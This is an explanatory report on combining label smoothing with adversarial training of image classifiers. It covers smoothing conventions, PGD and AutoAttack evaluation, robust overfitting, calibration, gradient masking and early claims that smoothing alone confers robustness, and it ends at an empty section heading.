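# Label smoothing in adversarial training: why uniform soft targets may not improve robustness

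## What are label smoothing and adversarial training?

Label smoothing trains a classifier on labels that are slightly less than certain. For example, a photograph labeled "cat" counts as mostly cat and, to a small and equal degree, as every other class. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. At each step, the training program alters the inputs in the way that most worsens the current model's predictions, then trains the model on the altered inputs. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) classifies label smoothing as a remedy for unreliable labels and adversarial training as a remedy for inputs that differ, at deployment, from the training data.

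Several published defences combine label smoothing with adversarial training, but researchers disagree about the combination. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tests many training settings and recommends moderate smoothing. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) warns that smoothing added directly to adversarial training "cannot guarantee reliable robustness", especially under strong perturbations. Much of the disagreement depends on how terms are defined, and the literature uses some of them inconsistently.

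### Labels, logits and loss

A classifier for K classes takes an input x, here an image, and computes K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, one per class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(z_i)}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. Training compares p with a target distribution q over the same K classes by means of the cross-entropy loss,

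$$\ell(q,p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k ,$$

and adjusts the weights of the network to lower this loss on average. The usual target is a hard label, which has probability 1 on the annotated class y and 0 on the rest, so that the loss reduces to −log p_y. A soft target spreads its probability over several classes.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing, and their argument starts from the gradient of this loss. With respect to the logit z_k it is simply p_k − q_k. Training therefore pushes on each logit until the probability matches its target. With a hard label that would require p_y to equal exactly 1, which softmax does not reach at any finite logits, so the pressure to widen the gap between the correct logit and the others never quite ends. They saw two dangers in this, overfitting and excessive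 confidence. Their remedy was to mix the hard label with the uniform distribution:

$$q^{\mathrm{LS}}_k = (1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of smoothing. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) uses the same formula and reports that in ordinary training label smoothing also improves calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

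Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the smoothed loss equals (1 − α) times the loss against the hard label plus α times the loss against the uniform distribution. For example, suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is the annotated class. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss against the hard label is 0.41 and the loss against the uniform distribution is 1.41, so with α = 0.2 the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 1.41, or about 0.61. The uniform target is the same for every image, so for a photograph of a cat it assigns "truck" the same probability as "dog".

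### Two conventions for the same word

The formula above spreads α over all K classes, including the annotated one. Other papers spread the smoothing amount over only the K − 1 wrong classes. For example, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the annotated class 1 − δ and each of the others δ/(K − 1), where δ is the smoothing amount. For ten classes, the two conventions compare as follows.

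| Target with K = 10 | Annotated class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 spread over all ten classes | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 spread over the nine wrong classes | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 spread over all ten classes | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 spread over the nine wrong classes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two conventions hardly differ at a smoothing amount of 0.2. At 0.9 with ten classes, the K − 1 convention gives exactly the uniform distribution, which removes the label entirely, while the all-K convention still slightly favors the true class. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used 0.9 in the all-K convention for the main experiments in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. Multiplying a K − 1 amount by K/(K − 1), which is about 1.11 for ten classes, gives the equivalent all-K amount.

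More confusingly, some papers report the weight that the annotated class keeps instead of the smoothing amount. In Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, λ is the probability on the true class, and the other classes share 1 − λ. With ten classes, λ = 0.8 is mild smoothing, while λ = 0.1 makes the target uniform, so it carries no information about the label. *Soften to Defend* uses both conventions. The level r in its smoothing formula grows with the smoothing, but in one of its theorems λ is the weight left on the original labels. The original 2015 paper used ε for smoothing, but in work on adversarial examples ε stands for the size of the attack. In this report, α is always the smoothing amount in the all-K convention, and ε is the size of the attack.

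### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the change, and this limit, ε, is called the perturbation budget. It usually applies to the largest change in any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm of the change). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, but all of them may change at once. Some experiments limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, and their budgets are on a different scale.

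Adversarial training builds the attacker into the objective. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, for training pairs (x_i, y_i) and a model f with weights θ, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y_i,\, f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta)\big)$$

where f now stands for the softmax probabilities. The inner maximum is the attack: for fixed weights, find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the perturbed images.

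Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it with a series of small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(y, f(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

One step of adversarial training with PGD then goes like this.

1. Take a batch of images (128 in the default set-up of Pang and colleagues) and add random noise to each, within the budget.
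2. Hold the weights fixed. Compute the loss on the noisy images and its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises. A common step is 2/255.
4. Clip. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original image goes back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation, typically ten times in all.
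6. Now hold the images fixed, compute the training loss on them, and update the weights to lower it.

Each new batch requires a new attack because the weights have changed. With ten attack steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. A faster variant, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses a single large attack step.

TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, trains with cross-entropy on the clean image and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the clean image and on its perturbed copy. The penalty's weight sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness.

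### Where the label enters

The PGD procedure uses the label both in the loss that the perturbation is meant to raise and in the loss used to update the weights. A developer who adds label smoothing has to decide whether to use the soft target in both losses.

Papers differ in which label they use for the attack, and some don't specify it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, state that they use the hard label to craft the perturbation and the smoothed label only in the training loss. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues also uses the original label for the attack and the softened one for the weight update. Naseer and colleagues mention the smoothed label only at the weight update. Yu and colleagues use a single symbol for the label in both parts of the min-max objective and later redefine it as a soft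 target. Taken literally, this would mean that the attack uses the soft target too.

The choice of label used to craft the attack can change the attack's direction. Suppose the model already gives the annotated class a probability of 0.95, and the smoothed target is 0.82. By the formula p_k − q_k, the gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to the correct logit is 0.95 − 0.82 = +0.13. An attack that climbs this loss tends to push the correct logit up, making the model more confident in the correct class. With the hard label, the gradient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the attack pushes the correct logit down, as intended. How often the smoothed label causes this problem depends on how confident the model is on its training images. Crafting with the hard label avoids it, with the minor theoretical drawback that the inner and outer problems then have different losses, so the procedure is no longer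 strictly a min-max problem.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error, which Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Ludwig Schmidt and others, define as the probability that *some* perturbation within the permitted set makes the classifier wrong. No practical attack tries every perturbation, so experiments report accuracy under a particular attack. For a deterministic model, this can only overstate the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. A reported robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the perturbation budget.

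The common quick test is to run PGD again, this time against the finished model, usually labeled PGD-10 or PGD-20 for ten or twenty steps. The usual stricter test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed in 2020. Two are versions of PGD that tune their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change that ratio, so a model cannot weaken the attack merely by producing small logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts toward the model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

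Accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack can differ by several points even when nobody suspects that a model's robustness is inflated. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD and hard labels. It reached 82.5% clean accuracy, 53.6% under PGD-10 and 48.5% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for all attacks. Gains from label smoothing have to be judged against this 5.1-point gap between tests.

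Robustness also depends heavily on when training stops. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied what is now called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on test images falls. The fall typically begins when the training schedule cuts the learning rate. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with PGD training and hard labels scored 47.7% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint (the weights saved when it was most robust), but 40.2% at the final checkpoint, after 200 passes through the data. Clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.4% between the two checkpoints, so testing on clean images alone would not have revealed the problem.

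Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared training budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255). They found that the late fall in test accuracy was marginal in ordinary training, where the budget is 0, and grew more severe as the budget increased. They trace most of this fall to training images that are hard to learn. Robust training accuracy on these images starts to climb just as robust test accuracy starts to drop, while easy images show no such change.

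Because of robust overfitting, a new training method may raise the robustness of the best checkpoint, or it may only slow the decline after it. The second kind of gain largely disappears when the baseline uses early stopping. In benchmarks that Pang and colleagues cite, early stopping matched the gains of almost all earlier improvements on PGD training. A comparison of label smoothing with hard labels therefore needs results from both the best and the final checkpoint.

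### What counts as a strong perturbation

The warning that label smoothing fails "especially" under strong perturbations is ambiguous. A perturbation may be strong because its budget is larger, such as 16/255 instead of the usual 8/255, or because a better algorithm found it within the same budget.

A larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one did and many more, so a given model's true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. A better attack at the same budget doesn't change the true robust accuracy, but it makes the estimate of it more accurate. Enlarging the budget only in training, only in testing, or in both gives three different experiments.

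Fu and colleagues showed how much a better attack can lower measured accuracy at the same perturbation budget. They trained a network with heavy label smoothing and no adversarial training. At 8/255, its accuracy was 74.8% under PGD-20 and 6.9% under one of the two self-tuning PGD attacks in AutoAttack. Under the same two attacks, an adversarially trained network's accuracy went from 51.2% to 49.4%. The smoothed network had adversarial examples that PGD-20 failed to find. This is a case of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look robust. The example is not evidence about what happens at 16/255.

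Yu and colleagues cite two works for the warning. In one of them, Pang and colleagues ran their experiments at 8/255 or practically the same value, so the study can support a claim about better attacks but not one about larger budgets. The open questions are whether mixing a uniform share into the labels makes an adversarially trained model harder to fool with the best available attacks at the usual budget, and whether the answer changes when the budget grows.

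## What does label smoothing do in ordinary training?

In ordinary training, with no attacker, label smoothing makes the loss rise when a network becomes too confident. The loss is lowest at a finite gap between the correct logit and the others, whereas with hard labels it keeps falling as that gap grows.

### Why the best logit gap is finite

The smoothed loss, as noted earlier, is (1 − α) times the cross-entropy with the hard label plus α times the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. The hard-label part keeps falling as the correct logit grows. The uniform part is lowest when all K probabilities are equal, and it grows without limit as any one of them approaches zero. Fu and colleagues rewrite the sum in terms of the margins M_i = z_y − z_i, where M_i is the lead of the correct logit over wrong class i:

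$$\ell_{\mathrm{LS}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i$$

The logarithm is the ordinary hard-label loss. Once the margins are large, it is close to zero, and widening them further reduces it by almost nothing. The other term adds a constant α/K for each unit of margin, however large the margin is, so beyond some point widening the margins increases the total loss. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) similarly describes smoothing as approximately a linear penalty on the distances between logits.

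The location of that point follows from the logit gradient, p_k − q_k, which is zero only when the prediction equals the target. The wrong classes all have the same target, so they must all trail the correct class by the same gap g. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to the exponential of the difference between their logits, which gives

$$e^{g} = \frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}, \qquad g = \ln\!\Big(\frac{K}{\alpha}-K+1\Big)$$

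For ten classes the values are as follows.

| Smoothing amount α | Target for the annotated class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | ln 91 ≈ 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | ln 41 ≈ 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | ln 16 ≈ 2.8 |

The gap also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, it is ln 9001, or about 9.1, even though the target for the annotated class is still about 0.90. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that the optimal logits are finite in the K − 1 convention too. The formula for g assumes that nothing besides label smoothing limits the logits. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) derives a version that includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In that version, weight decay acts like additional smoothing and narrows the gap.

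Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds each of the other nine by 6, which gives that class a probability of 0.978. With a hard label, the gradient on that logit is −0.022, and training keeps raising it. With α = 0.1, the target falls to 0.91, so the gradient is 0.978 − 0.91 = +0.068, and training lowers the logit. The two gradients always differ by 0.09. For an image the network still gets wrong, with a probability of 0.4 on the correct class, smoothing only weakens the upward push from 0.60 to 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it weakens the push from 0.10 to 0.01. Smoothing therefore has its largest relative effect on images the network already fits well.

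### Smoothing as a regularizer

A regularizer makes a network fit the chance patterns in its training set less closely. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* describes smoothing as the average effect of random label errors, where each annotated label is kept with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaced by a class drawn at random. If any label may be wrong, extreme confidence in it risks a large loss. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) analyzes a two-class model and finds that the best amount of smoothing rises with the share of corrupted labels, which is consistent with this description.

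The gains in accuracy are small. In the 2015 paper, label smoothing with α = 0.1 cut the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 23.1% to 22.8%. When Müller and colleagues compared α = 0 with α = 0.1, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. It did not improve on CIFAR-10 (86.8% and 86.7%) or on ImageNet (80.9% both times).

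### Calibration

Smoothing has a clearer effect on confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the n test predictions into bins by confidence, and in each bin B_b compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that are correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

If a bin holds predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and 80% of them are correct, its gap is 0.10. ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size. Because each gap is an absolute value, ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

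Müller and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) for two image classifiers and an English-to-German translation model. They compared hard labels, label smoothing, and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T chosen after training. Temperature scaling changes the confidences but not the predicted class.

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
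|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by half or more on every task, but temperature scaling did slightly better each time without retraining. Müller and colleagues did not tune α extensively on ImageNet, however. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee good probabilities overall. With smoothing, the translation model had a lower ECE and its translations scored higher, but it gave the correct next words a worse average log-probability than the hard-label model did.

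A network can be calibrated even when its target is 0.91 on every training image. Müller and colleagues found that the training images of a class form a tight cluster in the network's last hidden layer, but the test images spread out from it toward the other classes, so the network's confidence still varies on test images. It may not vary by the right amount, though, because α is a fixed setting that doesn't depend on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. For example, a network that is right 99% of the time on easy images becomes underconfident if it reproduces the 0.91 target on them.

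Later researchers have mostly criticized this uniformity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, divided test images into ten equal groups, ranked by the smallest perturbation that changed an ordinary network's prediction. Overconfidence was generally worst in the groups that were easiest to attack, although on ImageNet the most fragile group was relatively well calibrated. ECE was close to zero in the most robust groups. They then gave each group its own amount of smoothing, adjusted during training by the difference between confidence and accuracy on held-out images. This calibrated networks better than earlier smoothing methods, particularly on data unlike the training set. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, object that standard smoothing addresses only overconfidence, although training samples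 can also be underconfident, and propose a method that detects both.

Plain label smoothing is still used. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes it at α = 0.1 among the calibration methods it benchmarks. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) proposes it for language models, after finding that training them to follow instructions made them more overconfident in every language tested.

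### What the logits lose

The optimum puts every wrong class at the same distance from the correct one. A network trained on hard labels can give a photograph of a cat a higher logit for "dog" than for "truck", and a more doglike cat an even higher logit for "dog". Smoothing penalizes these differences. Müller and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer for three classes at a time and found broad clusters under hard labels, but tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle under smoothing. Smoothing also almost eliminated the gradual transition between images of poodles and images of tench, a fish, that appeared under hard labels.

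The lost information matters in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Those probabilities are useful because they contain information beyond the label, such as which wrong classes an image resembles. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with hard labels and dropout (random removal of units during training), and another with smoothing instead of dropout. The smoothed teacher had a lower error rate (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%).

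The CIFAR-10 experiment is the cleaner comparison, because the two MNIST teachers differed in dropout as well as in their labels. In it, smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to α = 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of hard-label teachers did better than both groups. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gave about which of 600 training images was the input. Late in training, the estimate was only slightly above the one bit needed to tell the two classes apart.

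### The information-bottleneck account

Discarding detail about the input is not always a fault. The information-bottleneck principle treats it as a goal. It calls for a representation T of the input X that retains as much information as possible about the label Y, subject to a limit on how much it retains about X:

$$\max_T\ I(T;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;T)\le r$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) takes T to be the model's output and proves that label smoothing reaches optimal solutions of this problem. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit any output on every training input and that no input appears with two different labels.

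Under the second assumption, the label is all that is worth knowing about a training image. The optimal trade-off is therefore a straight line along which each bit retained about the image is a bit about the label, until the label is fully known. With ten equally common classes, this happens at 3.3 bits, which is where hard-label training ends. Raising α moves the optimum down the line until, at α = 1, the output does not depend on the image. Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs with α from 0 to 0.9, and the results on the training data lay on the predicted line.

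This result is limited because, as Kudo notes, useless solutions also lie on the line, such as an output that gives the true label part of the time and a blank the rest. The proof also covers only the output, so Kudo tested the internal layers by experiment. In one test, the images were CIFAR-10 photographs partly covered by handwritten digits unrelated to the label. A second classifier could recover much less about the digit from the last hidden layer of a network trained with label smoothing than from that of a network trained with hard labels. Label smoothing did not significantly improve accuracy on the photographs.

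The account fails when people label the same image differently. CIFAR-10H contains labels from many people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On this dataset, Kudo found better trade-offs than uniform smoothing can achieve. Kudo thinks this is probably because the uniform distribution doesn't reflect which classes resemble each other.

### Why smoothed confidence ranks errors less well

Many applications must decide which predictions to discard. Selective classification rejects the predictions with the lowest confidence and keeps the rest. How well this works depends only on how the confidences rank the predictions, and good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.80 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidences cannot separate its errors from its correct predictions.

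In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a third network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, changing only α. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models had to answer every time. As the models rejected more predictions, those trained on hard labels soon did better, and more smoothing widened the gap. To keep the error rate among accepted predictions at 1%, the smoothed ImageNet models had to reject nearly everything.

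Xia and colleagues trace the effect to the logit gradient. Compared with hard-label training, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\mathrm{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Take two predictions with equal confidence, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 50% chance. At α = 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the pushes are about 0.095 and 0.050. Training thus holds down the sound prediction almost twice as hard as the doubtful one, and the doubtful one moves up the ranking. The argument concerns gradients during training, but evaluation images showed the matching pattern: at equal confidence, a smoothed network's wrong predictions had larger top logits than its correct ones.

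The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and had each model accept only its most confident 10%, or 9,088 images.

| Training | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
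| α = 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

In networks already trained with smoothing, dividing the logits by their overall size and ranking predictions by the largest normalized logit recovers most of the lost performance. This does little for networks trained with hard labels, whose top logits hold no comparable extra information about errors.

### Are adversarially trained models overconfident?

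The calibration argument for label smoothing assumes that the network is overconfident. Most ordinary networks are, but adversarial training lowers confidence even without smoothing. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, each with a network of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, meaning that their average confidence on wrong predictions was lower, even on clean images.

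Low confidence on errors does not make a network well calibrated, because the network may have low confidence in everything. Grabinski and colleagues caution that the robust models were not always better calibrated than the ordinary ones, especially on unperturbed images. The robust models were also no better at assigning lower confidence to their errors than to their correct predictions on these images. In two of the pairs, the probability that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.90 and 0.93 for the ordinary networks, and 0.85 and 0.88 for adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. Under PGD, the robust networks did better, with 0.96 for both, compared with 0.09 and 0.28 for the ordinary networks. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, since some robust models also had extra training data.

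In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested how far an attacker can shift the uncertainty of RobustBench models. They also argue theoretically that adversarial training leaves a model less confident than the true class probabilities warrant. This may be because the training objective sets the network's confidence on perturbed images, which it often gets wrong, so its confidence is too low on clean ones. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) do the opposite of smoothing by adding training examples that expose underconfidence, in order to correct it.

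If a model is underconfident on clean images, smoothing lowers confidence that is already too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose an adversarially trained network classifies 85% of clean images correctly with an average confidence of 0.75. Its ECE is then at least 0.10. If smoothing lowers the average confidence to 0.70 without changing accuracy, ECE is at least 0.15.

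Better calibration on clean images is therefore a doubtful reason to add label smoothing to adversarial training, and regularization is a more plausible one. Smoothing weakens the gradient most on images the network already fits closely, so it could slow robust overfitting even if the network is underconfident on clean images.

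## Does label smoothing alone make a model robust?

Label smoothing adds almost no computation to training, whereas adversarial training multiplies the computation needed. In 2019, three papers reported that label smoothing could give a network much of the robustness of adversarial training without using adversarial examples. Their evidence came mostly from FGSM, PGD and similar attacks. A year later, Fu and colleagues showed that better attacks at the same budget break a smoothed network almost completely.

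### Why smoothing might help

The case for smoothing starts from an estimate of how far an image lies from the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat each logit as a linear function of the pixel values near the image. The fastest way to close the correct class's lead over a wrong class j is then to move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The smallest budget that changes the prediction is

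$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator, called the gradient gap, is the rate at which an attacker can close the logit gap. The estimate is good for small perturbations. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. But on MNIST, where the budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, it predicted 56.7% and the measured accuracy was 95.3%.

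Adversarial training shrank both gaps, but it shrank the gradient gap much more. Shafahi and colleagues therefore asked whether shrinking the logit gap directly, by smoothing the labels, would also shrink the gradient gap. On MNIST it did, but the logit gap collapsed just as far, and robustness fell slightly. Networks with α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 all scored 0.00% under 40-step PGD.

Combining label smoothing with Gaussian noise (normally distributed random changes to the pixel values) in the training images changed the result. With α = 0.2 and noise, MNIST accuracy under the same attack reached 76.8%, compared with about 12% for noise alone and 93.2% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with α = 0.95 and noise scored 53.9% under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network.

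That lead depends on the loss that the attack maximizes. When PGD-20 maximized the margin loss (the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one), the smoothed network scored 40.7% and the adversarially trained one 46.9%. A network's true robust accuracy can be no higher than the lower of its two scores, so it is at most 40.7% for the smoothed network and 45.8% for the adversarially trained one. By this measure, the best smoothed CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues tested reached 43.0%, which is still below adversarial training.

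Logit squeezing, a related method that penalizes large logits directly, beat it at first. However, one squeezed network's accuracy under attack fell from 49.7% to 40.9% when Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000. In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) discuss the same combination of Gaussian noise with smoothing or squeezing in relation to gradient masking.

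### Variants that choose where the probability goes

Label smoothing need not spread α evenly. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, replace the uniform distribution in the smoothed target with some other distribution q′, and show that the loss then equals

$$-\log p_y + \alpha\Big(z_y - \sum_{k} q'_k z_k\Big)$$

The second term penalizes the correct logit's lead over a weighted average of the logits, where q′ sets the weights. Four choices of q′ are compared.

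| Variant | Where α goes | Lead that the loss penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equally to all wrong classes | Over the average wrong class |
| Adversarial | To the class with the lowest logit | Over the weakest class |
| Boltzmann | To all wrong classes, more to those with lower logits | Over a weighted average |
| Second-best | To the wrong class with the highest logit | Over the closest rival |

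The adversarial variant is named for raising the loss more than any other target that leaves a probability of at least 1 − α on the annotated class. The Boltzmann variant has a temperature setting that moves it between the adversarial and standard variants.

Goibert and Dohmatob tested these variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They attacked the models with FGSM, its multi-step version BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W). The last two have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that fools the model. They report that smoothing generally made models more robust than hard labels did and was competitive with adversarial training. The following accuracies are for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, with attack budgets given as fractions of the pixel range.

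| Training | BIM, budget 0.2 | BIM, budget 0.4 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 11.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Standard, α = 0.005 | 81.7% | 81.5% | 2.2% |
| Standard, α = 0.1 | 70.0% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, α = 0.1 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 4.2% |
| Second-best, α = 0.1 | 35.9% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 49.8% | 44.2% |

The row for α = 0.005 is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. The annotated class keeps a target of 0.995, yet accuracy under BIM rises from 11% to 82%. Doubling the attack budget lowers the smoothed network's accuracy by 0.2 points and the adversarially trained network's by 44. Under C&W, the same amount of smoothing makes no useful difference. BIM most likely got stuck near its starting point and could not use the extra budget.

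The C&W results on larger networks are also weak evidence. In a footnote, Goibert and Dohmatob concede that they ran too few C&W iterations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and on SVHN, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

Gradient masking cannot explain the gain in one example, which uses linear classifiers on data with normally distributed features. There, a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so no attack has to search for it. Classifiers with adversarial smoothing were more accurate under perturbation than the classifier that is optimal on clean data, especially at small α. Smoothing can therefore improve robustness in principle, but this result may not carry over to deep networks, whose gradients, unlike a linear classifier's, vary with the input.

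### More steps, and an attack without gradients

The clearest early warning about label smoothing came from a paper that recommended it, *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019). Summers and Dinneen trained a ResNet-18 on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with smoothed labels. At a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, it was more accurate than an adversarially trained network under FGSM and nearly as accurate under short PGD attacks. They then ran PGD for 1,000 steps. On 1,000 of the test images, they also ran SPSA, which needs no gradient because it estimates a direction from the model's outputs at nearby points.

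| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD-5 | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD-10 | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD-20 | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD-1000 | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% |

The adversarially trained network lost almost no more accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, while the smoothed network kept losing it. The attack without gradients reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to nearly the same low figure as 1,000 steps of PGD. On two other datasets, even PGD-20 reduced accuracy with smoothing to 0.2% (CIFAR-100) and 1.3% (SVHN). Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing gives only mild worst-case robustness but makes adversarial examples much harder to find. Their final method uses smoothing as part of adversarial training.

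### How the smoothed network breaks

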